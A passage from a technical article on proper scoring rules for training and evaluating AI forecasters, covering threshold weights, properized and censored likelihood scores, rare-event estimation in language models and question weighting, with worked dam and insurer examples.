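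Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used two members of the family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), among five rewards for training a language-model forecaster. Beta(2,8) is the one that stresses low probabilities. Scaled so that the weights total 1, it is

v(c) = 72 c (1 − c)⁷,

which peaks at 12.5% and averages 20%. Its worst penalties are uneven. A forecaster who says 0% before a disaster earns −0.8, and one who says 100% before an uneventful year earns −0.2. Outcome weights of 4 and 1 would produce the same ratio between the worst cases, but they would also tilt the best report, and Beta(2,8) does not.

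The table compares the weight that each rule puts on a threshold with the weight it puts on 50%:

| Threshold | Brier | Logarithmic | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 0.25 | under 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 2.4 | under 0.001 |
| 5% | 1 | 5.3 | 8.9 | under 0.001 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 5.3 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Beta(2,8) emphasizes moderately low probabilities, not tiny ones. With the totals equalized, it puts more weight than the Brier reward on thresholds between about 1.5% and 38%, and less on everything outside that range. Reporting 1% for the 5% dam costs only about 3.6 times as much as the coin error, far below the logarithmic rule's thirteen. A designer worried about one-in-a-thousand events would do better with the logarithmic rule than with Beta(2,8). (Turtel and colleagues also clip every report to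 between 0.1% and 99.9%, so their rewards can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million one.)

Buja and colleagues suggest matching the average of the weights, α/(α + β), to the threshold that matters. For the dam, that threshold is 1/11, which is the average of both Beta(1,10) and Beta(2,20). Multiplying both parameters by the same number above 1 concentrates the weight around the average, until in the limit only the official's own decision counts. Putting all the weight on one threshold is usually a bad idea, because it gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish 10% from 90%, which are both above 1/11. Designers also rarely know the ratio of harms precisely, so it makes sense to spread the weight over the plausible range of thresholds.

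Threshold weights matter only when a forecaster can't match the true probability on every question, because they determine which errors it should prioritize reducing. If it could match them all, every strictly proper score would lead it to the same reports. Buja and colleagues therefore expected the largest gains for rigid models, such as linear ones, that cannot fit every probability at once, and smaller gains for flexible ones.

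An uneven score also depends on how the question is worded. If a forecaster believes a dam has a 5% chance of failing this year, the honest answer to "Will the dam fail this year?" is 5%, where Beta(2,8) is sensitive. But if the question is "Will the dam survive the year?", the honest answer is 95%, where the same rule gives almost the same score to forecasts of 95% and 99%. The designer has to code the disaster as "yes" throughout, or swap the two parameters when the wording is reversed.

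*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) scores AI agents that restate, at every step of a task, their chance of eventually succeeding. The paper adds up the step scores with positive weights fixed in advance, by default larger for early steps, and proves that the total is strictly proper. One of its three example scores is Beta(2,4), with success as the "yes" outcome. Under the standard formula, an agent that is certain of success and fails then loses at most a third of a point, while one that is certain of failure and succeeds loses two-thirds. Beta(4,2) swaps these penalties and also rewards honesty, so a user who mostly fears overconfident agents would want it instead.

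### Thresholds for quantities

For a quantity such as tomorrow's water level, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier rewards for endless yes/no questions of the form "Will the level be at most z?" The threshold-weighted version, which goes back to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and which Gneiting and Ranjan revived as an alternative to outcome weights, multiplies each question by a weight:

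−∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a level at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed level y turned out to be at most z and 0 otherwise. A threshold here is a level in metres instead of a probability. The designer sets w(z) before anyone knows y, so every question keeps a fixed weight whatever happens, and a sum of proper scores with fixed positive weights is proper.

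A common choice is to set the weight to 1 above some danger level and 0 below it. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, found that the resulting score is the ordinary CRPS computed after raising every value below the danger level to that level, in both the forecast and the observation.

Suppose the danger level is 10 metres, and a forecaster gives an 80% chance of 6 metres and a 20% chance of 12. If the water reaches 7 metres, the scorer treats the forecast as 80% for 10 and 20% for 12, and the observation as 10. The reward is −0.08, a small penalty for an unnecessary warning. If the water reaches 13 metres, the reward is −2.28. A forecaster who raises the 20% to 50% gets a higher reward in the flood, but gets −0.50 if the water reaches only 7 metres. Outcome weights that count only floods would ignore the 7-metre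 case, so they would not penalize the exaggeration.

This version of the score ignores differences below 10 metres, so changing the forecast from 6 metres to 3 never changes the reward. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023), an article on software for computing such scores, describes smoother weights that rise gradually towards the danger level and never reach zero, which keeps some incentive for honesty at every level. It also warns that a weighted score may have less power to tell two forecasters apart overall, though it should be better at detecting differences in how they forecast the outcomes of interest.

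### Scoring estimates of very rare events

A language model that answers billions of requests will eventually produce outputs that testers never saw. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study methods for estimating how often a model produces a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They needed a score that handles such numbers sensibly, and built one from the threshold weight

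v(t) = (t + ε)^(−α).

The exponent α sets how steeply the weight rises near zero. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when a method estimates exactly zero, as methods that search for triggering inputs often do.

Suppose the true probability is q, and compare an estimate ten times too low with one ten times too high. The cost of an error adds up the distance from q, times the weight, over every threshold between the estimate and the truth. The low estimate misses by less in absolute terms, but it crosses thresholds closer to zero, where the weights are larger. Ignoring ε, the formula in the paper gives these ratios:

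| α | Familiar score it resembles near zero | Cost of tenfold underestimate divided by cost of tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 0.01 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | none | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 4.8 |
| 3 | none | 100 |

The second row shows that, for a one-in-a-million event, the logarithmic rule penalizes a tenfold overestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate. This may surprise people who think of it as the rule that punishes missed disasters, though it does penalize a report of exactly zero without limit. Parulekar and Liu suggest an exponent of 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for routine product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. At 6, a tenfold underestimate is penalized about 350,000 times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

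Even so, the lopsided penalty gives an estimator no reason to exaggerate. If it thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million, its best report is the average, about one in two million, whatever the exponent. A steeper exponent penalizes low estimates more, but it scales the gain from the last small step up to the average and the loss from the first small step past it by the same factor, so the average is still the best report.

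Parulekar and Liu also combine many events into one figure. With most exponents, the raw penalty for a tenfold error depends on how rare the event is. To correct for this, they multiply each event's penalty by q^(α−2−γ), where γ sets an optional extra weight on the rarest events. They argue that this is harmless because the multiplier does not depend on the estimate. That argument holds if the estimator has the exact value of q. If it does not, q is part of what it is trying to predict, so the multiplier acts as an outcome weight. With γ at 0 and α at 1.5, the estimator in the example has the lowest expected penalty if it reports one in ten million. With α at 3, the best report is close to one in a million. The multiplier disappears when γ equals α − 2, as it does at α = 2 with no extra weight. Parulekar and Liu use the combined figure only to compare finished methods, so the incentive does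 not affect the estimates, but tuning an estimator on this figure would train it to skew its reports.

Their comparison also shows that an honest emphasis can change a ranking. They tested estimators on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers, using true frequencies from about four billion random inputs. Their own method, which searches among the model's internal activations, was centred closest to the truth, while an older one, quadratic logit decomposition, tended to overestimate. At α = 1.5 the new method won on two models and roughly tied on the third. At α = 2 the older method came out ahead, because overestimating protected it from the heavily penalized errors. Neither method adjusted its estimates to the score, so the emphasis only changed how heavily each kind of error was penalized.

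### Letting the formula do the tilting

Designers have to think about probabilities to set threshold weights, but many start from outcomes and want, for example, a failed dam to count ten times as much as one that holds. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general repair for such rules. For an improper score S and each possible estimate p, p\* is the report that would maximize the expected score under S if the forecaster believed p. The forecaster then reports p, and the scorer awards S(p\*, y) instead of S(p, y).

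This properized score is always proper, provided a best report p\* exists for every p. To prove this, suppose a forecaster believes q. If it reports q, the scorer enters q\*, the report with the highest expected reward under S given that belief. If it reports some other r, the scorer enters r\*, which can't have a higher expected reward. The forecaster gains nothing by distorting its report because the scorer already makes the distortion that most raises its expected reward.

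Brehmer and Gneiting present this as a special case of an older, broader construction, and point to economists, meteorologists and statisticians who had used it without naming it. In the broader version, which Dawid and Musio also prove in one line, the scorer can turn the report into any kind of action. In the official's case, if the scorer turns each reported probability into whichever of "evacuate" and "wait" is better at that probability, and sets the forecaster's score to minus the resulting harm, the result is the single-threshold score for 9.1%.

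For the dam, start from the logarithmic reward with a weight of w₁ if it fails and w₀ if it holds. The best report under these weights is the tilted one, p\* = w₁p / W, where W = w₁p + w₀(1 − p). Putting it into the weighted score gives

S\*(p, 1) = w₁ ln(w₁p / W),

S\*(p, 0) = w₀ ln(w₀(1 − p) / W).

With weights of 10 and 1, a forecaster who believes 5% can expect the following:

| Report | Weighted log reward, expected | Properized reward, expected |
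|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.312 | −1.286 |
| 5% | −1.547 | −0.934 |
| 10% | −1.251 | −1.031 |
| 34.5% | −0.934 | −1.830 |

The best report moves from 34.5% back to 5%. The highest reward is −0.934 in both columns because the scorer converts an honest 5% into 34.5% before applying the weights.

The properized score is proper, so it must be a mixture of decision thresholds, and the mixture reveals what the outcome weights have become. By the formula for S(p, 1), the threshold weight at p is the slope of the reward for a "yes" divided by 1 − p. The slope of ln(w₁p / W) is 1/p − (w₁ − w₀)/W. Over a common denominator the numerator is W − p(w₁ − w₀), which simplifies to w₀, so the slope is w₀/(pW). Multiplying by w₁ and dividing by 1 − p gives

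v\*(p) = [1 / (p(1 − p))] × [w₁w₀ / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))].

The first factor is the plain logarithmic rule's own threshold weight, and the second is the remaining effect of the outcome weights. For weights of 10 and 1, the second factor is 9.2 at 1%, 6.9 at 5%, 1.8 at 50% and 1.05 at 95%. The tenfold weight on failures has become an emphasis on low probabilities that keeps forecasters honest. The expected penalty for reporting 1% for the 5% dam is now about 58 times the penalty for reporting 46% for a fair coin.

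In principle, a designer could get the same rewards by training on the weighted score and dividing the weights out of the reports afterwards. But the properized score is safer if training is incomplete. A model that starts out reporting its honest 5% maximizes its expected reward by continuing to report 5%. Under the weighted score, if training hasn't yet shifted that report, the later correction would wrongly cut it to 0.5%.

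The emphasis largely stops changing the relative penalties once p is far below 9%, because the second factor levels off near 10 and the score behaves like the ordinary logarithmic rule multiplied by ten. For a one-in-a-million event, a tenfold overestimate would still be penalized nearly five times as much as a tenfold underestimate. Raising the weight on failures extends the effect to lower probabilities, but even an enormous weight, with w₀ held at 1, brings the second factor only to 1/p. At low probabilities that corresponds to an exponent of 2 in Parulekar and Liu's score, so a designer who wants a steeper penalty has to choose the threshold weights directly.

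The same outcome weights also have different effects under different base rules. Properizing the Brier reward multiplies its threshold weight by w₁²w₀²/W³. With outcome weights of 10 and 1, this factor is about 33 at a threshold of 5%, 0.6 at 50% and 0.11 at 95%, a much stronger shift than under the logarithmic rule. Saying that one outcome is ten times as important as the other therefore doesn't specify a score unless the designer also chooses the base rule.

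### When properizing does not help

A score can be properized only if a best report exists, and some scores have none. The linear score, for example, rewards a forecaster with the density the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Concentrating the forecast more tightly around the most likely value keeps raising the expected reward. In the limit, all the probability is on a single point, and that distribution has no density. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the linear score can't be properized unless the allowed forecasts are restricted.

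Their second example sets the penalty to the squared error divided by the variance that the forecaster claimed. Claiming a larger variance always lowers the penalty, so no report is best. A cap on the variance restores a best report, but everyone then claims the maximum, and properizing leaves only the squared error of the reported average, with no reward for an accurate variance. For yes/no events, a best report usually exists, because reports run from 0 to 1 inclusive and any score that varies continuously over that range has a best report.

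Even when a reward has a best report, that report may carry very little information. Absolute error used as a reward, −|p − y|, is the linear rule shifted down by one, so the best report is again 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer to the forecaster's belief. The properized version depends only on which side of 50% the report is on. It gives 0 if the outcome the report rates as likelier happens and −1 otherwise, so all its threshold weight is at 50%. This makes it proper but not strictly proper, and a forecaster whose belief for the dam is 5% loses nothing by reporting 45%.

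Scores that raise the error to a power above 1 do better, because each belief then has its own best report. Under a cubed error, for example, the best report for a 5% belief is about 19%. The scorer can therefore tell all beliefs apart, which makes the properized score strictly proper.

Linear rewards are easy to mistake for proper ones. *REHEARSE* (2025) has language models play a game in which they answer questions, state their confidence and are scored by one of two rules. One rule adds the stated confidence minus 1/k if the answer is right and subtracts the same amount if it is wrong, where k appears to be the number of answer options. The paper calls this rule strictly proper, but a model with a 70% chance of being right on a four-option question scores 0.18 on average if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. The rule differs from negative absolute error only by amounts that don't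 depend on the stated confidence. In the experiments, it calibrated models almost as well as the logarithmic rule, with an average gap of 0.011 in expected calibration error. But the models used the game's transcript as context for later answers, so the result is little evidence of what the linear rule would do as a training reward.

*SanSi* (2026) describes a model that spreads probability over a set of options, and identifies the same flaw in the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, its expected reward is the probability it gave to the right option, so it learns which answer to give but not how probable that answer is. *SanSi* corrects this by subtracting from each reward the probability the model gave to the sampled answer. A wrong answer then receives a lower reward if the model was confident in it, and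 a right answer receives a higher reward if the model thought it unlikely. Averaged over samples, the training updates point in the same direction as those of the Brier reward. In three runs, the calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for a model trained on a supervised loss, and accuracy differed by at most a percentage point.

Outcome weights cause problems when one of them is zero. If an uneventful year has no weight, the scorer enters 100% for everyone who thinks failure is possible, and their properized logarithmic reward is 0 whatever they say and whatever happens. The formula gives the same result, since w₁w₀ is zero and no threshold has any weight. Properizing has then removed the incentive to report honestly along with the incentive to exaggerate. For a quantity such as the water level, zero weight below 10 metres does less damage, and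 the properized score keeps the same information about the levels above 10 as dividing out the weights would.

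## Censored scores that focus on a region of outcomes

Properizing a logarithmic reward that counts only the outcomes in some region gives a formula known as the conditional score. Suppose an insurer asks a model for the chances that next year brings no loss, a moderate loss or a catastrophe. The model's best estimates are 90%, 8% and 2%, and the insurer cares about the last two outcomes. Call these the region A, and let F(A) be the total probability that the report f gives them. The conditional reward is

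ln( f(y) / F(A) ) if the outcome y is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by F(A) turns the report into probabilities that apply once a loss is known to have happened. For the honest report, these are 80% for a moderate loss and 20% for a catastrophe. A model that reports 50% for no loss, 40% for a moderate loss and 10% for a catastrophe implies the same 80% and 20%, so it earns the same reward whatever happens. The conditional score is proper because exaggerating the danger never raises the expected reward, but multiplying all the loss probabilities by the same factor never lowers it either. An insurer who believed the second report would expect a loss every other year instead of every tenth.

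### Counting how often the region occurs

Diks and colleagues, who had found the bias in outcome-weighted scores, proposed the conditional score as one replacement and a better one alongside it, in their 2008 working paper and then in a 2011 journal article. Diks and colleagues split each observation into two stages. The first reveals whether the outcome is in the region, and the second reveals which outcome it is. The conditional score uses only the second stage, and only when the outcome is in the region. Including the first stage adds ln F(A) when the outcome is in the region and ln(1 − F(A)) when it is not. Since ln(f(y)/F(A)) + ln F(A) is just ln f(y), the total is

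ln f(y) if y is in A, and ln(1 − F(A)) otherwise.

This is the censored likelihood score. Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that it lies beyond some limit, as when a bathroom scale stops at 150 kg. Here the scorer censors on purpose by treating everything outside the region as a single outcome.

The table gives expected rewards for the insurer's model, with the probabilities in the order no loss, moderate loss, catastrophe:

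| Report | Log reward, loss years only | Conditional | Censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 8 / 2 (honest) | −0.280 | −0.050 | −0.375 |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | −0.119 | −0.050 | −0.743 |
| 0 / 80 / 20 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −∞ |
| 90 / 2 / 8 | −0.363 | −0.133 | −0.458 |

Only the censored score makes the honest report the unique best one.

Diks and colleagues tested the fix in a simulation. They drew 10,000 series of 2,000 values from a normal distribution and scored two forecasts on values below −2.5, a region that contains only about 12 values per series. One forecast was the true distribution, and the other was a Student-t distribution with fatter tails. The wrong forecast got the better outcome-weighted score in almost every series. The right forecast did better on the conditional and censored scores, and its advantage was clearer on the censored score.

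With only three outcomes, though, the censored column is the same as the ordinary logarithmic reward, because "no loss" is the only outcome outside the region and there is nothing to merge it with. The two scores differ only when at least two outcomes lie outside the region. This would happen if the insurer also asked how good a loss-free year will be, and the model split its 90% into 60% for a small profit and 30% for a large one. Swapping these two numbers would lower the model's expected reward by 0.208 under the ordinary rule and by nothing under the censored one. Swapping the 8% and the 2% would lower it by 0.083 under both. The censored rule therefore emphasizes the region only by dropping penalties for errors outside it, while penalties for errors inside it stay the same.

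### From the logarithmic rule to other scores

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) extends both ideas beyond the logarithmic rule. Any proper score has a conditional version, which rescales the forecast inside the region so that it totals one, scores that, and gives zero for outcomes elsewhere. Holzmann and Klar prove that this version is proper, and that if the original score is strictly proper, a report ties with the honest one exactly when the two are proportional inside the region, as with the 50/40/10 report. To break such ties, they add a strictly proper score for the yes/no question "Will the outcome fall in the region?", with F(A) as the reported probability. In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) describe the two parts as addressing how large the extreme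 events are and how likely they are. Using the logarithmic rule for both parts gives the censored likelihood score.

The designer has to choose the second score, which evaluates the region's total probability, and that choice can determine which mistakes are penalized more. Suppose a region has a total probability of 1%, split 80/20 between a moderate loss and a catastrophe. One forecaster gets the total right but splits it 50/50. Another gets the split right but doubles the total to 2%. If the conditional part is a Brier score (the sum of squared errors over the outcomes), the wrong split adds 0.0018 to the expected penalty. The wrong total adds 0.0002 if the second score is also a Brier score, and 0.0031 if it is logarithmic. The first forecaster therefore does much worse than the second when the second score is Brier, but better when it is logarithmic.

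de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, which appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026, remove this second choice. They censor the forecast and the outcome, then apply the original score once. In the general version the designer gives each outcome y a weight w(y) between 0 and 1, and the region consists of all outcomes with a positive weight. The censored forecast F♭ keeps the probability w(y)f(y) on each outcome and moves everything left over to one extra outcome, written ∗. For a base score S, the censored score is

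S♭(F, y) = w(y) S(F♭, y) + (1 − w(y)) S(F♭, ∗).

If every weight is 1 or 0, the scorer merges the outcomes outside the region into the single outcome ∗ and scores the forecast over the resulting set of outcomes. If an outcome has a weight of 0.3, the scorer gives the average score that would result from recording the true outcome 30% of the time and ∗ the other 70%.

Their main theorem says that if S is strictly proper for the censored forecasts, S♭ is *strictly locally proper*. This means three things:

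- Two forecasts that agree inside the region get the same score, whatever happens.
- No report has a higher expected score than the honest one.
- A report ties with the honest one only if it agrees with it everywhere inside the region.

To prove this, suppose the forecaster believes P and reports F. Its expected censored score is the ordinary expected score for reporting F♭ about an outcome with distribution P♭, because the scorer censors the outcome in the same way whatever the report. Since S is strictly proper, only a report with F♭ = P♭ maximizes this expected score. Inside the region, each censored probability is the original probability times a known positive weight, so F♭ and P♭ match if and only if F and P match there. This last step fails for the conditional score because it divides by F(A), which depends on the report, so forecasts that assign different total probabilities to A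 can become identical.

The same argument shows that a forecaster's expected loss from a wrong report is the loss the base score would impose on the merged forecasts. De Punder and colleagues count this as an advantage over the composite score because it preserves the designer's original choice of score, but it also preserves that score's weaknesses. In the 1% region above, the censored Brier score penalizes the wrong split by only 0.000018 and the doubled total by 0.00017, because the Brier score barely responds to errors in probabilities so close to zero. With a logarithmic base score, the penalties are 0.0019 and 0.0031. Focusing a Brier score on rare catastrophes therefore gives a forecaster little incentive to distinguish between them.

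With scores that measure distance, such as the CRPS, the scorer also has to decide where to place ∗, because it has no defined distance from an outcome such as 12 metres of water. If the region is everything above a danger level, placing ∗ at that level gives the threshold-weighted CRPS. For a region in the middle, such as inflation between 1% and 3%, the censored and threshold-weighted scores can rank forecasts differently. de Punder and colleagues give an example with three equal intervals, where the true chances of landing below, inside and above the region are 20%, 40% and 40%. One forecast says 40/40/20 and another 20/60/20, each spreading the probability evenly within an interval. The first is exactly right about the region and gets the best possible censored score. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranks the second higher because it is right about the chance of landing below. That is a bias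 if only the region matters, but de Punder and colleagues concede that some users also care on which side of it the outcome falls. A central bank surely does, since it would respond to 5% inflation and to falling prices in opposite ways.

### Jim, Pam and the silver ball

de Punder and colleagues illustrate the need for a focus with a small game. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim draws one and wins a car if it is silver. Neither Jim nor his friend Pam knows the numbers. Jim guesses one silver, four orange and one blue, and Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue.

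Under the logarithmic rule, the expected reward that a forecaster loses by reporting f when the truth is p is the sum of p ln(p/f) over the outcomes, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For all three colours:

- Jim: (1/6) ln 1 + (1/3) ln(1/2) + (1/2) ln 3 = 0.318
- Pam: (1/6) ln(1/2) + (1/3) ln 2 + (1/2) ln 1 = 0.116

Pam is closer to the truth, mostly because she is right about the blue balls, which come up half the time. But Jim wants to know his chance of winning the car, and on that he is exactly right while Pam doubles it. Merging orange and blue into "not silver" leaves a truth of 1/6 and 5/6, which Jim matches. Pam's merged forecast is 1/3 and 2/3:

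- Jim: (1/6) ln 1 + (5/6) ln 1 = 0
- Pam: (1/6) ln(1/2) + (5/6) ln(5/4) = 0.070

The ranking reverses. The two forecasts would tie under the conditional score, since both give a probability of 1 that a silver ball is silver. Scoring only the draws that come up silver would favour Pam, because she gave silver the higher probability. Holzmann and Klar defend rankings like the censored one by arguing that, for someone who cares only about the region, a forecast that is poor outside it is just as useful as one that is good everywhere.

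### Why nothing changes on a yes/no question

After the merging, Jim and Pam are answering a yes/no question, whether the ball will be silver. If they had been asked only that, there would have been nothing to merge. The dam question already has only two outcomes, "fails" and "does not fail". If "fails" is the region, the censored logarithmic reward is ln p after a failure and ln(1 − p) otherwise, which is the ordinary logarithmic rule with no extra emphasis on disasters.

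Fractional weights don't help. Outcome weights of 10 and 1 correspond to weights of 1 for a failure and 0.1 for an uneventful year. The censored reward for an uneventful year is then

0.1 ln(0.1(1 − p)) + 0.9 ln(0.9(1 − p)) = ln(1 − p) − 0.325.

The constant at the end doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty for each error is unchanged. With the Brier score, the same weights multiply the plain reward by 1.82 and subtract a constant, so the relative importance of errors doesn't change either. A designer who wants to emphasize failures on a yes/no question has to use threshold weights instead.

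This limits how much censored scores can offer AI forecasters trained on yes/no questions, such as the Polymarket questions that Turtel and colleagues used. The scores become useful if the designer asks for a number or a time, such as how many homes a flood will damage or when a dam will fail.

### Scoring events that have not happened yet

Questions about timing have a natural region, which is the period the scorer has observed so far. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) applies censored scores to medical forecasts of the time until an event. A study may end before some patients have the event, and researchers then know only that it had not happened by the last check. For a study that ends at a fixed time c, the logarithmic version of the score is ln f(t) if the event happens at time t before c, and ln(1 − F(c)) if it does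 not, where f is the forecast probability density and F(c) is the forecast probability of an event by c.

The same formula could correct the bias in training sets that keep only questions resolved by a cutoff date. Such a set would include a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 only if the war had begun by the cutoff. If the model instead gave a probability distribution over the date of a civil war, the designer could score every forecast at the cutoff, without discarding countries still at peace or waiting until 2036. The score for a country still at peace would be the logarithm of the probability the model gave to peace lasting at least until the cutoff.

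Jonkers and colleagues also use the censored score to train models. Their model generates possible event times, and the training procedure cuts these off the same way the study cut off the real ones. A censored score then compares the two. On synthetic data, this worked substantially better than naive training on the cut-off times. When follow-up varies from patient to patient, they average the score over the end dates compatible with each observation. This assumes that, given what is known about a patient, the end of follow-up carries no further information about when the event would happen. That assumption would fail for a question set in which journalists stop following a country because it looks safe.

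### The region cannot depend on the forecast

The proof of strict local propriety assumes that the scorer censors outcomes the same way whatever the forecaster reports. In 2023, Mitchell and Weale proposed a score that breaks this condition, for a purpose other than comparing rival forecasts. Its region is the central part of the forecaster's own distribution, excluding a total probability of α in the tails. An outcome y inside the region earns ln f(y), and one outside earns ln α.

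de Punder and colleagues show what happens if someone uses it to compare forecasts anyway. Take a forecaster who believes in a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If α is above about 5.2%, claiming a variance of one half earns more than the truth. At α = 10%, for example, the honest report has an expected reward of −1.34 and the overconfident one −1.28. By claiming too little uncertainty, the forecaster raises its density near the centre and shrinks its own region, so more of the bad surprises fall outside, where the penalty is fixed at ln α however extreme they are.

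A training pipeline that defined "the tail" as the worst 10% of the model's own forecast would create the same incentive. The designer should set the region beforehand, for example as losses above a given sum. Jonkers and colleagues found a related problem in their experiments. When a score's weights were computed from the forecast under evaluation, the score sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution.

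### Reports outside the region

A strictly locally proper score does not penalize a forecaster for how it divides probability among outcomes outside the region, as long as the total there is right. The insurer's model can assign 60% to a small profit and 30% to a large one, or the reverse, or 90% and 0%, and its censored reward will be the same in every year. This does no harm if the insurer uses the model only to set reserves against losses.

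The swap matters as soon as someone else uses the forecast. Suppose a small profit is 10 million and a large one 50 million. These outcomes contribute 21 million to expected earnings under the honest probabilities and 33 million under the swapped ones. A finance director who plans dividends from the second figure would overspend, even though the model had earned the highest possible reward in training. The same problem arises if the insurer later moves the region, say to study unusually good years, or if users see the full distribution and assume that training tested all of it. A general-purpose AI forecaster is likely to face all of these situations, because its developer can't know in advance which outcomes each user will care about.

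One remedy is to add some of the ordinary score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that a sum of proper scores is strictly proper if at least one of them is. If a tenth of the plain logarithmic reward were added to the censored one, swapping the two profits would lower the expected reward by 0.021, a small loss, but enough to make the honest report the only best one.

The designer can also give each user a region and add up their censored scores. For the insurer, the designer could count the score for losses ten times and the score for profits once. Every probability then affects at least one of the two scores, so only the honest report earns the highest expected score. Swapping the probabilities of the two profits lowers the expected score by 0.208, as under the ordinary logarithmic rule, but swapping those of a moderate loss and a catastrophe now lowers it by 0.83 instead of 0.083. If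 the designer had used the same factor of ten as an outcome weight on losses, the model would have done best by reporting a 53% chance of a loss instead of 10%.

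## Keeping the plain score and putting the stakes in questions and decisions

Threshold weights, properized scores and censored scores all build the stakes into the scoring formula. A designer can instead train the model on a plain Brier or logarithmic reward and let whoever uses the forecast account for the stakes when deciding what to do.

### One forecast for many decisions

The probability that a dam will fail is separate from the harm a failure would do. A model can learn to estimate the probability from past outcomes. The harm depends on who lives downstream and what they could lose, which can change in a week.

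If a needless evacuation does *a* units of harm and a missed failure does *b*, the authorities should evacuate when the chance of failure is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). For harms of 1 and 10, this gives the earlier threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. (Counting the 1 unit of disruption even when the dam does fail would only raise the threshold to 10%.) On a summer weekend, when the campsites below the dam are full, a missed failure might do 30 units of harm. The threshold then drops to 1/31, or 3.2%, so without retraining the model, the authorities should evacuate on a 5% forecast that would have meant waiting in winter.

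This works only if the forecast is honest. An official who applies the 1/11 threshold to a report tilted by outcome weights of 10 and 1 counts the harms twice, with these results:

| True chance | Tilted report | Decision from honest report | Expected harm | Decision from tilted report | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.8% | Wait | 0.05 | Wait | 0.05 |
| 2% | 16.9% | Wait | 0.20 | Evacuate | 0.98 |
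| 5% | 34.5% | Wait | 0.50 | Evacuate | 0.95 |
| 20% | 71.4% | Evacuate | 0.80 | Evacuate | 0.80 |

Across a hundred dams, each with a 2% risk, the official would order 98 needless evacuations to avoid missing two failures, doing 98 units of harm to prevent 20. Users who weigh the harms differently would also make bad decisions. For example, a farmer who should move the cattle only when the chance passes 50% would move them at 9.1%.

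### Weighting questions

A designer may still want the model to work harder on dams than on film awards. Question weights do this. With a weight of w, fixed in advance and applied whatever happens, the expected reward is

q w S(p, 1) + (1 − q) w S(p, 0) = w [ q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0) ].

The term in brackets is the ordinary expected reward. Since w is positive and does not depend on p, the report that maximizes this term also maximizes the product, so a proper score stays proper. With a weight of 10, reporting 1% for a dam with a 5% risk lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.016 instead of 0.0016, and exaggerating the risk to 9% lowers it by the same amount.

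The weights matter because no model gets every question right. Suppose a small model cannot tell large dams, with a 5% risk, from footbridges, with a 1% risk, so it gives both the same forecast. If the training set has equally many of each, the best shared forecast under the plain Brier reward is 3%. If dam questions count ten times as much, it is 4.6%, which is close to right for the dams and well off for the footbridges. Training will also favour changes that improve dam forecasts over changes that improve footbridge forecasts. Once the model can tell the two apart, its best forecasts are 5% and 1% whatever the weights.

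A weight chosen after the outcome is known doesn't have this protection. If an editor marks which of last year's questions "turned out to matter", most of the marked questions will be about dams that failed, so the marks will act as outcome weights.

A weight set in advance can also distort forecasts if it depends on information the model lacks. Suppose inspectors flag 80% of the dams that will fail and 10% of those that will hold, and the designer gives flagged dams a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1. Without access to the flags, the model's honest estimate for a dam is a 5% risk of failure. But the average weight is 8.2 if the dam fails and 1.9 if it holds, so the model maximizes its expected score by reporting 18.5%. If the model is given the flags, its honest reports become 29.6% for flagged dams and 1.2% for the rest, and no other reports score higher on average.

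Finally, the weight must not depend on the report. A designer might multiply the Brier reward by ten whenever the model reports more than 9.1%, reasoning that alarms have consequences. A model whose estimate is 12% would then have an expected reward of −1.056 if it reports 12% and −0.107 if it reports 9%. For any estimate between 9.1% and about 92%, the best report is just under the 9.1% threshold, so the official would hardly ever receive a warning.

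Question weights cannot make underestimates count for more than overestimates on the same question. This approach uses the decision threshold to do that, so someone has to apply the threshold.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

An official can compare a forecast with 9.1% by hand, but an AI agent that decides for itself has to combine its own probabilities with the stakes it is given. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models do this. Each model could either answer and state its confidence or abstain. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100.

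The arithmetic is the same as in the dam example. A model with a chance q of being right gains q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering, so it should answer only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 10, that threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

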